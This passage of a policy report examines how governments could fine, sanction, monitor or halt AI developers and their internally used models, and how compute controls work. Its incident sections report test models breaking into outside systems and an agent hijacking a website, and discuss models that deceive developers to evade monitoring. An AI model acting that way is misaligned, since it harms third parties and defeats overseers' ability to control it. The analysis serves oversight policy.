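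In the British case, a tribunal held in October 2023 that the UK's data protection law did not cover Clearview's processing, because by then its customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It ruled that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. The regulator had won on jurisdiction, but it still had no obvious way to collect the fine.

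Regulators and campaigners have since turned to the people who run the company. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Managers who never visit Europe could ignore a criminal case too, but it would make travelling there risky, which may deter them more than another uncollected fine.

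### Comparing the maximum fine with what can be seized

Under Article 299 of the EU's main treaty, the European Commission can enforce a fine directly through the national courts of any member state. A court could freeze a company's bank account, seize its equipment or take money that European customers owe it. The treaty gives the Commission no such power in China or the United States.

Alibaba's turnover in the year to March 2025 was about 996 billion yuan (€127 billion), so its maximum fine under the AI Act, at 3% of turnover, would be around €3.8 billion. Alibaba also has a lot of business at stake in Europe, including its AliExpress shopping site, cloud data centres in Germany and a logistics hub at Liège airport. Lawyers would argue about which subsidiary owed the money if the case went that far, but Alibaba would probably pay or withdraw Qwen from its official pages in Europe first.

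DeepSeek doesn't publish its turnover, and its maximum fine may be only €15 million. The company has no known office or data centre in the EU, so the Commission might find little to seize beyond payments from European customers and perhaps some trade marks. A developer that only gives its weights away would have even less. For companies like these, the practical maximum is what they have in Europe when the fine falls due, plus the value they place on future business there.

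Before threatening a fine, then, an official should find out what the company owns locally and who pays it.

### What trade pressure can reach

A state can also threaten to shut a developer out of its market. This works on companies that want to sell there, and it can work before the state issues any order. Slaughter and May expect some providers to delay products in Europe or keep them out to avoid the rules. But when the developer of an open-weight model leaves a market, the copies people have already downloaded remain there.

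The United States has further options because much of the world's technology and money passes through American companies. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department often refuses. The requirement can apply to suppliers outside the United States if the product is American or depends heavily on American technology.

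A listing restricts what the company can receive, but does not stop Americans from buying its products or using its models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* wrongly describes a listing as blocking American access to a laboratory's technology. Someone in Ohio who downloads weights from a listed Chinese company is importing them, and published weights are outside the export rules anyway. The same person would need a licence to send the company unpublished code or technical advice.

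Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and its record fits this reading. It kept publishing open-weight models, including the one that rivalled Mythos Preview at building attack tools. The listing may have made Zhipu's chips more expensive or its training slower, but it did not remove any models from circulation. It may also have deterred some cautious business customers, who often avoid listed companies even when dealing with them is legal.

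Commerce's supply-chain powers come closer to controlling use. In June 2024 the department used them against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, barring new sales in the United States from July and updates from the end of September. Kaspersky closed its American business. Customers could legally keep using the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Downloaded weights keep working without updates, so a similar ban on a Chinese developer would mainly affect its hosted service and the companies that resell its models.

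Financial sanctions are harsher. When the Treasury Department puts a company on its main blacklist, it freezes the company's US property and bars Americans from almost all dealings with it, usually including receiving goods or services. Read broadly, this ban could cover a free download from the company's own page. But in 2022, when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that ran on open-source software, it said Americans could still copy the code and put it online. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the parts of the software that nobody could change or control, because they were nobody's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

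Weights that members of the public already hold look rather similar, and a court might rule the same way. Sanctions and supply-chain bans also rest on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block the government's ban on TikTok downloads. No court has decided whether model weights qualify for it.

These measures also harm the state that uses them. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. A developer that expects its government to bargain the restriction away has less reason to change its behaviour.

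### Action against distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models through "industrial-scale" distillation of American ones, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory was a non-binding warning, and no blacklisting had followed by mid-October.

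Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An American company can close such accounts without going to court, but it has to find them first, and the customers can return through resellers under other names. The government could also impose sanctions under a January 2023 law against foreigners who steal important American trade secrets, though it is debatable whether answers that a company sells to the public are secret.

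How much these measures would achieve depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that, according to one American official, Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, effective action would lengthen the open-weight lag and give defenders more time. Either way, the benefit would be limited to future models, because nobody can take back what a published model has already learned.

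### Agreement with the origin state

A state's remaining option is to ask the government with jurisdiction over the developer to act. Beijing could shut down a hosted Chinese model as quickly as Washington shut down Fable 5, and it could stop a company from publishing new weights.

China and the United States have signed joint statements but have not agreed to stop models at each other's request. Both were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, which created no duties. In Seoul the following May, the Chinese company Zhipu and 15 other companies voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level that each company sets for itself. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a real but very narrow commitment. China signed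 the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not.

Distillation has since worsened relations between the United States and China. When American officials raised it in talks in July 2026, the Chinese side reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In September Representative Ro Khanna called for a treaty with China that would ban AI systems from improving themselves and allow inspections inside laboratories (Barbu, *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, 2026). Inspections would give foreign regulators the information they most lack, but both governments would have to let outsiders into companies they regard as strategic assets.

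Europe has the same problem with the United States as with China. According to Uuk, the EU supports a plan by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed. Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. The EU also cooperates on AI safety with Canada, South Korea and Singapore, and belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes (Elcano Royal Institute, *Risk without borders*). These partnerships help regulators share tests and methods, but most of the models EU officials might want to stop come from the United States or China.

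A modest agreement might be easier to reach than a treaty. Two governments could name officials to take urgent calls about dangerous models, share test results, and ask their own developers to delay publication for a few weeks while the other side reviewed the evidence. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors or accept a foreign order. The agreement would work only if the warning came before the developer uploaded the model, and if the government receiving it believed that the danger was real and that the request wasn't a way to hold back its companies.

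## Models used only inside the developer

If a domestic developer has never released a model, a government order could stop all use of it, which no order can do once a model's weights are published. But officials may have no legal grounds to act before release, and they may not know that the model exists.

Internal use can last a few months or the model's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

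An internal model can be more dangerous than the public version of the same weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give their researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Companies may also let the model read private code, change experimental programs, start training runs and use other AI systems, none of which an ordinary public chatbot can do on the company's servers. Some of the work done with internal models is AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI says it aims to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

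### Laws that start at release

Most product-safety law begins to apply when a company puts something on sale. A faulty toaster on a test bench endangers only a few engineers, so regulators can wait until it reaches a shop. But staff at AI developers put a model to work, and give it access to real computers, while they are still training and changing it.

Kwon and Casper compared how the EU AI Act, two American state laws and one federal bill treat internal models. They found three gaps that recur across them:

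- The law may not make clear whether internal use creates any duties. Exemptions for research add to the confusion, because using a model to help build its successor is both research and everyday business.
- Developers assess their models at set times, but internal models change continually. Staff might assess a model in January, then train it on company data and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change seemed big enough to report.
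- Regulators can't see for themselves which internal models exist. Before they can demand information, they must show that the law covers the company or the model, and they may need that same information to show it.

Their comparison describes the four as they stood in January 2026:

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | When does anyone look again? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
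| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once the model is part of a working system | When capabilities change materially, in the provider's judgement | A general safety framework and serious incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Every quarter, with a yearly review of the developer's framework | Risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a link to New York | As in California | Risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
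| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | On paper, but with no means of enforcement | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The ban in the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the testing programme for years while using a very capable model internally. Officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

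### What California and New York require

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has nearly identical rules on internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public reports they require still depend on release. But they also place separate duties on large frontier developers, which in California means companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. These companies must:

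- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight;
- review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months;
- say in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use.

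Neither law defines "extensively". The word might refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on it. A developer could have 50 researchers working with a new model for two months and honestly believe this was still testing.

These laws mainly require reporting, and neither sets up a procedure for ordering a developer to stop using a model. A developer that breaks SB 53 risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for the companies concerned.

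*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices and then checks what they say. Kwon and Casper found little checking in the text of either law. Officials get summaries without the test data behind them and have no independent way to check their accuracy. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. The state will also have to respond if AI systems begin to do AI research entirely by themselves.

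### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act does not explicitly say whether it covers internal use. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, finds four ways to argue that it does:

1. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, and its definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin arguably does exactly that.
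2. It covers providers that place a system on the market, which can mean supplying it free of charge for use in a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as one example. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "market".
3. It covers any organisation in the EU that uses an AI system under its own authority, and doesn't exclude organisations that built the system themselves.
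4. It covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output. A model in California might design an experiment that the company's Paris office then carries out.

These arguments are strongest for finished AI systems. For general-purpose models on their own, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, and the Commission's powers to evaluate, restrict and fine concern these models. A developer could therefore argue that those powers do not cover a model it never offers to anyone.

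Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, supports both sides. It treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always do this, because staff can do little with a model's weights without an interface, tools and permissions. But the recital also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

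Pistillo quotes this exclusion only in a footnote, though it may be the best argument a developer has. Much depends on the word "essential". A model that tidies up meeting notes would be exempt, but a developer would find it much harder to call a model inessential if it writes most of the code for the company's products or helps train its next model. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which would include almost any frontier model. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them as articles do, so the exclusion's scope will remain uncertain until a case arises.

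Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts systems and models that a developer has specifically built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Read broadly, this exception could cover a model that only does AI research. Pistillo thinks it is much narrower, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research and exempts the latter only until the developer puts the resulting model into service.

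He bases the boundary on a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a full-scale production process. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would count as science, but a model that improves a company's training methods or helps it use its chips more efficiently would not.

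He acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU privacy law defines scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A developer might also use a model to discover a general method of learning and later use that method in a product. Still, a company that uses one model to build a better one for sale would struggle to show that science was its *sole* purpose.

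Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes into service. Pistillo reads this as applying before any deployment, internal or external, so the exclusion would end on the day staff began using the model for real work. There may be no single day when that happens, because use often grows from a few experiments to daily reliance without anyone deciding that it should. California's term "extensively" has the same problem.

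On balance, Pistillo's reading seems right for a frontier model that does daily commercial work in a European office. It is weaker if an American company keeps the model away from its European staff, which would be easy to do. Even where the Act applies, officials would learn less about internal models than about released ones. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, under which they assess risks throughout a model's life but must send the Commission a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. For a model they treat as internal, the Commission would mostly see a high-level description of their safety procedures.

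The remedies fit internal models badly too. Restriction, withdrawal and recall under Article 93 concern models available to others. To stop a company from using a model internally, the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model first and then present the halt as a way of reducing risk.

### What Congress might add

The SAFE AI Act draft would address internal models most directly, because its tests would come before internal use and so would not depend on a release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also make companies maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Combined with CAISI's power to limit capability growth, this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

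The draft allows a limit on the pace of growth to apply to either capabilities or the inputs that produce them, such as compute. Inputs are easier to count, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on inputs would allow faster progress each year. Limiting capabilities addresses the concern more directly, but it requires good tests, and a company near the limit would have a reason to test late or less thoroughly.

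Support for such limits comes partly from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed starting with American rules and extending them to other countries later.

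Testing before internal use would probably be among the measures that wait 18 months. Until then, officials would have only the Commerce Secretary's emergency halting orders, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as meant for "a serious and immediate danger". The July version of the FRONTIER Act was more explicit about what such an order could cover. Its section 8 would have let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The Secretary could also have issued a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Any bill meant to reach internal models needs to name internal use, because a company could read a power to stop "deployment" as covering only release.

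### How officials might find out

In 2026 the public learned of incidents involving OpenAI's models either late or from the company itself. In July OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, and that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier but "kept it under wraps" (quoted in Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

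Both incidents had victims outside OpenAI, who could have noticed the damage and gone public. If a model did similar damage only to its developer's own network, no outsider would have anything to notice. Officials would then depend on one of these sources:

| Source | What it can reveal | How late | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | The developer's own view of its internal risks | Up to three months, or longer if the developer doesn't consider the use extensive | The developer decides what to include |
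| Incident reports | That something has already gone wrong | From 24 hours to 15 days after discovery | Nobody notices, or the incident falls outside the definition |
| Whistleblowers | Matters the company has left out or played down | Unpredictable | Few people know, and they risk their careers |
| Outside auditors | Whether the company follows its own rules | Probably months | They see a sample, and the company pays them |
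| Resident evaluators | New models and new uses as they appear | Perhaps days | The company keeps a project from them |
| Compute or power records | How much hardware is busy | From minutes to a month | They don't show which model is running, or for whom |

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines of the duties already in law. Both states require them within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If a developer takes three months to notice that its agents have broken into a website, it can legally report the break-in three and a half months after it happened.

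Regulators may not hear about problems with an internal model, depending on how the law defines an incident. The state definitions cover actual harm and also models that deceive their developers to escape control or monitoring. The draft federal Great American AI Act would not require actual harm, but it leaves out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The best definition for internal models would probably include deception and not require actual harm, because a model that hides its activity from its developer is a warning sign even if nobody has been hurt.

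Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps, and several came forward in the summer of 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. But its protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a strange program on the company's servers may have to rely on more general employment law. RAISE had no whistleblower rules when Kwon and Casper compared the two laws.

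### The White House accord and its auditors

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 the White House unveiled an executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

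The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, handles the follow-up. The accord had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

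A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so officials could wait a long time for a finding. The pledges are also not binding, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among the six. The accord may still be useful, because auditors who start work now will learn where companies keep their records and what their internal models do. A later law could build on that knowledge.

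Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to share. They complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal deployment and release.

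### Evaluators on the premises

Evaluators stationed inside a developer could learn of a new model while it is still in training, whereas a quarterly summary might not reveal it until later. Other dangerous industries already have outsiders on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, with access to live monitoring data. The Pentagon stations staff inside its contractors' factories, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites this arrangement in proposing independent examiners inside AI companies.

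Anthropic has begun to try this voluntarily. Its chief executive wrote in November that the company was working with embedded evaluators who have "employee-like access" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This improves on sending summaries to a state office. But employees of a large company often can't see its most secret projects, so evaluators need a right to see the full list of models and training runs, including those most staff don't know about. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. And evaluators who spend years in the same offices may come to share the company's views, a familiar problem in bank supervision.

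Even with full access to a model and all its logs, evaluators may find it hard to tell what the model is doing and could misjudge it. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Irwin reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was harder to monitor than earlier models.

Computing and electricity records are harder to fake, but they reveal very little about internal use. A server with eight high-end chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 500 such servers running internal agents would use 5 megawatts. At a data centre whose load rises and falls by 50 megawatts a day with customer demand, nobody would notice that on the electricity bill. These records are more useful for spotting a large training run or checking what a company has already told the evaluators.

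The law could require developers to notify the regulator when they begin a large training run, whether or not they intend to release the model. This simple duty would do more than any of the methods above to solve the problem of unknown models. RAISE goes part of the way by requiring large developers to register with New York's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, but the register lists companies, not their internal models. The EU's notice requirement for models that will pass 10^25 operations comes closer, if it applies to models the developer doesn't plan to release.

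None of this helps with a model inside a foreign company. The US government has no right to demand reports from a laboratory in Beijing or to send auditors or evaluators there, so it would have to rely on intelligence or on what the Chinese government chose to share. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The US could learn of an accident that way, but probably not of a powerful model working as its developer intended.

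### What a halt has to switch off

Inside a company, "stop using the model" could mean several different things, and an order would need to deal with each of them:

- Staff access. The company can close the chat page and coding tools to its employees within minutes. Engineers who can reach the stored weights could still start another copy, so it has to lock those files as well.
- Running agents. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It can carry on after the employee who started it has gone home. The company has to end each running job, cancel those that are due to start later, and withdraw the passwords and keys that it gave the agents.
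- Training. The order should say whether staff may go on using checkpoints from a run that has ended. The company may also be training other models on the halted model's answers, and the order should say whether that has to stop.

The order must also specify which models it covers. Kwon and Casper point out that one internal model can split into many variants as different teams adapt it. If officials name only the original, the company could comply and still use a version that its coding team has retrained. A workable order would list the checkpoints and cover anything derived from them.

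Officials may want some use to continue. Safety researchers need to run the model to find out what went wrong, and an order can shut out people who could help, as the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 threatened to shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. A company might also be using the model to watch for attacks on its network or check the behaviour of other models, and switching it off suddenly would remove that protection. An order could allow a few named people to use one copy on computers with no outside connection, while banning all other use.

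Shutting down a model is much easier with practice. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues of recent proposals in California and Congress that somebody has to know what evidence would justify a shutdown, who may order it, and whether the procedure works. A company that has never practiced a shutdown may discover halfway through one that its customer payment system depends on the model. Drills cause little disruption by comparison, and a regulator could require one every year.

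Verifying that a company has stopped using an internal model is harder than ordering it to stop. Officials can't test the model from outside, and busy chips don't show that it is still running, because the company will have moved other work onto them. The best evidence would come from the software that assigns jobs to chips and the records of who opened the weight files, both of which the company controls. Resident evaluators could inspect these on the day of the order and return unannounced. Without them, the government would mostly have to take the company's word that it had complied.

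Penalties can make a developer's statements about its internal models more reliable. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal models can do or what the company uses them for. They also mention refusing permission for external releases until the company complies with the rules on internal use. This last penalty might be the strongest against a company that depends on selling access to its models, and to enforce it officials need only check whether a public product is on sale.

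### Keeping a dangerous model in-house

A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to release but keep using it internally. According to Pistillo, AI researchers commonly assume that the models a company uses internally are often its most capable. Kwon and Casper warn that such models may stay internal if rules focus on release.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would have used it as customers, which is a substantial benefit. It does not protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because that model still has powerful tools and a network connection. In OpenAI's July incident, models that were still being tested reached another company's systems.

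Internal models can also be stolen. Kwon and Casper describe the protections a valuable internal model would need, including computers cut off from the internet, strict limits on who can use it and checks on suppliers. These measures cost money and slow down research, so a company racing its competitors is tempted to put them off. If thieves posted the weights online, the state would face all the difficulties of a published model, without the months of preparation that a planned release allows.

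A developer can also use an internal model to build the next one faster. Suppose a regulator blocks the release of a model that doubles the speed of its developer's research. The company loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model, and a successor that would have taken a year now takes six months. That leaves the regulator less time to prepare to assess a more capable model. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would need a separate rule on internal use to prevent this.

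### The case for leaving research alone

Many people who would accept controls on release still object to controls on research. A laboratory may produce dozens of variants of a model in a week. If each needed a three-day government test before any employee could try it, research would nearly stop. Safety research would suffer too, since it sometimes involves deliberately making a model that misbehaves. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly written rule could discourage useful experiments.

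Their answer is to base duties on how the company uses a model. A rule could apply once the company relies on the model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. Most experimental variants would never qualify. But regulators would again depend on the company to tell them when a model does. Regulators could instead apply the duties once the total compute used to run a model passes a threshold. A threshold is easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models that run a lot and miss some dangerous ones that run a little.

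Companies also worry that regulators would expose their secrets. An office that held test results and details of training methods for every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for spies, and public-records laws might force it to disclose some of that information. These risks are a good reason to secure the office and hire trustworthy staff, but a weaker reason to give regulators nothing, because banks, drug companies and nuclear operators routinely hand over confidential information under rules that protect it. Evaluators who read the documents on the company's premises would not need to take copies away.

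Competition with China is another concern. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent fully automated self-improvement, so he evidently thinks the United States can accept some delay. Lifland and colleagues argue that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. That is probably true of companies that depend heavily on American models. The limits would do much less to slow laboratories that make their own discoveries, and nobody outside China knows how many of those there are.

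These objections are strongest against a rule that makes researchers wait for permission. They are much weaker against a duty to tell the regulator about large training runs or to let evaluators watch, since neither delays an experiment. A government could start with those two duties and reserve the power to halt for models that its evaluators had seen do something alarming. The risk is that the evaluators might recognise the danger only after a model had acted on it.

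## Compute: chips, data centres and rented cloud capacity

A model needs chips whether its weights are public, foreign or kept inside a company, and chips, unlike weights, cannot be downloaded. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they fill big buildings with specialised chips and draw a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips, and officials can count them and measure how much work they do. Only a few companies can do the hardest steps of chipmaking.

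Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The United States and a few allies can therefore decide who gets advanced chips, while most other states can act only on data centres in their own territory.

The point about detection holds for clusters of thousands of chips, but a single server with eight chips is about the size of a small fridge and uses less electricity than a restaurant kitchen. The effect of a compute control therefore depends on how many chips the unwanted activity needs.

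### Training a model and running it

Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose weights Moonshot published in July, shows how much training and inference differ in the compute they need. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives a total of 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, because the model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess but a realistic one for a model of this size, training took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, at six operations per active weight per token. If a current high-end chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, that is 5.2 million chip-hours, or about three weeks on 10,000 chips. Experiments and failed runs would add to this.

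Eight chips are enough to run the result, so an official who wants to stop people using K3 today would have to control inference.

### How many chips a published model needs

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A trillion weights at four bits each need about 500 gigabytes. AMD's MI355X, a current high-end chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two are just enough to hold such a model. In practice an operator would use three or four, because the chips also have to store the text each user is working on.

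For K3, the same calculation gives 1.4 terabytes. According to the hosting company Featherless, Moonshot trained the model to work at about four bits per weight, so users don't have to compress it further and lose quality. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes because some parts are stored less compactly. Six MI355X chips could hold it, and AMD tested it on eight, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for users' text.

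The number of people a chip can serve depends mostly on its speed. Producing one token takes about two operations per active weight, or 2.1 × 10^11 for K3. An MI355X can in theory do about 5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, but a chip serving users spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. If it runs at 5% of its peak, it produces about 1,200 tokens a second, enough for 24 users at 50 tokens a second each.

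| Activity | Chips needed | What a compute control could do |
|---|---|---|
| One person or small group using K3 | 8, in one server | Very little, since one server is easy to rent, buy or hide |
| A thousand people using K3 at once | About 42 | Something, since the operator needs a data centre and a supplier |
| A million agents running K3 at once | About 42,000 | A great deal, since few companies have that many |
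| Training a model like K3 | About 10,000 for three weeks | A great deal, but only before the model exists |

These figures are rough, and a different assumption about efficiency could easily double or halve the middle two. Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service, which fits the estimate for a thousand users. A million agents would need more than 80 megawatts, assuming two kilowatts per chip including cooling.

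A user who can tolerate slow output can run K3 without AI chips, because the file fits in two terabytes of ordinary server memory. The processor has to read about 55 gigabytes of active weights for each token, and the memory can supply perhaps 500 gigabytes a second, which limits output to about nine tokens a second. That is slow for a chatbot but may be enough for someone who leaves a program searching for software flaws overnight.

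Smaller models need much less compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Large fleets of AI agents may not need the biggest models. Epoch AI's upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist assumes that they run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Compute controls therefore affect companies that train large models, serve them to the public or run them in large fleets, but barely affect a small criminal group with one server. They are the wrong tool for an official who mainly fears a single skilled attacker. They are much better suited to countering mass automation, such as a foreign state running a hundred thousand copies of a hacking agent at once.

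### Five tools, and what each can do

States have used or proposed five main tools, most of them designed for foreign developers. They do much less to constrain a domestic company that uses its model only internally.

| Tool | Foreign developer's model | Domestic company's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Make the next model slower or costlier to train | No effect, because the chips never leave the country |
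| Location checks on chips | Reveal that someone has moved chips to a forbidden country | Confirm which building the chips are in, which officials can already find out |
| Licensing or metering of data centres | Work only where the state controls the site or the supply of chips | Could cap training, or cut off capacity in an emergency |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Show which foreign companies are renting chips | Add little, because the cloud company already knows its customer |
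| Controls on remote access | Deny the developer rented chips in other countries | No effect, unless the company has a foreign parent in a listed country |

The United States has required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy changed direction twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The revision caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to keep unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

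In November BIS tightened the rules again by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American law therefore controls chips much more closely than models.

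### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. A great deal of compute is for rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, some 9 million were commercially available. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.)

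The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent based in one of those places. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. BIS considers applications case by case, and exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

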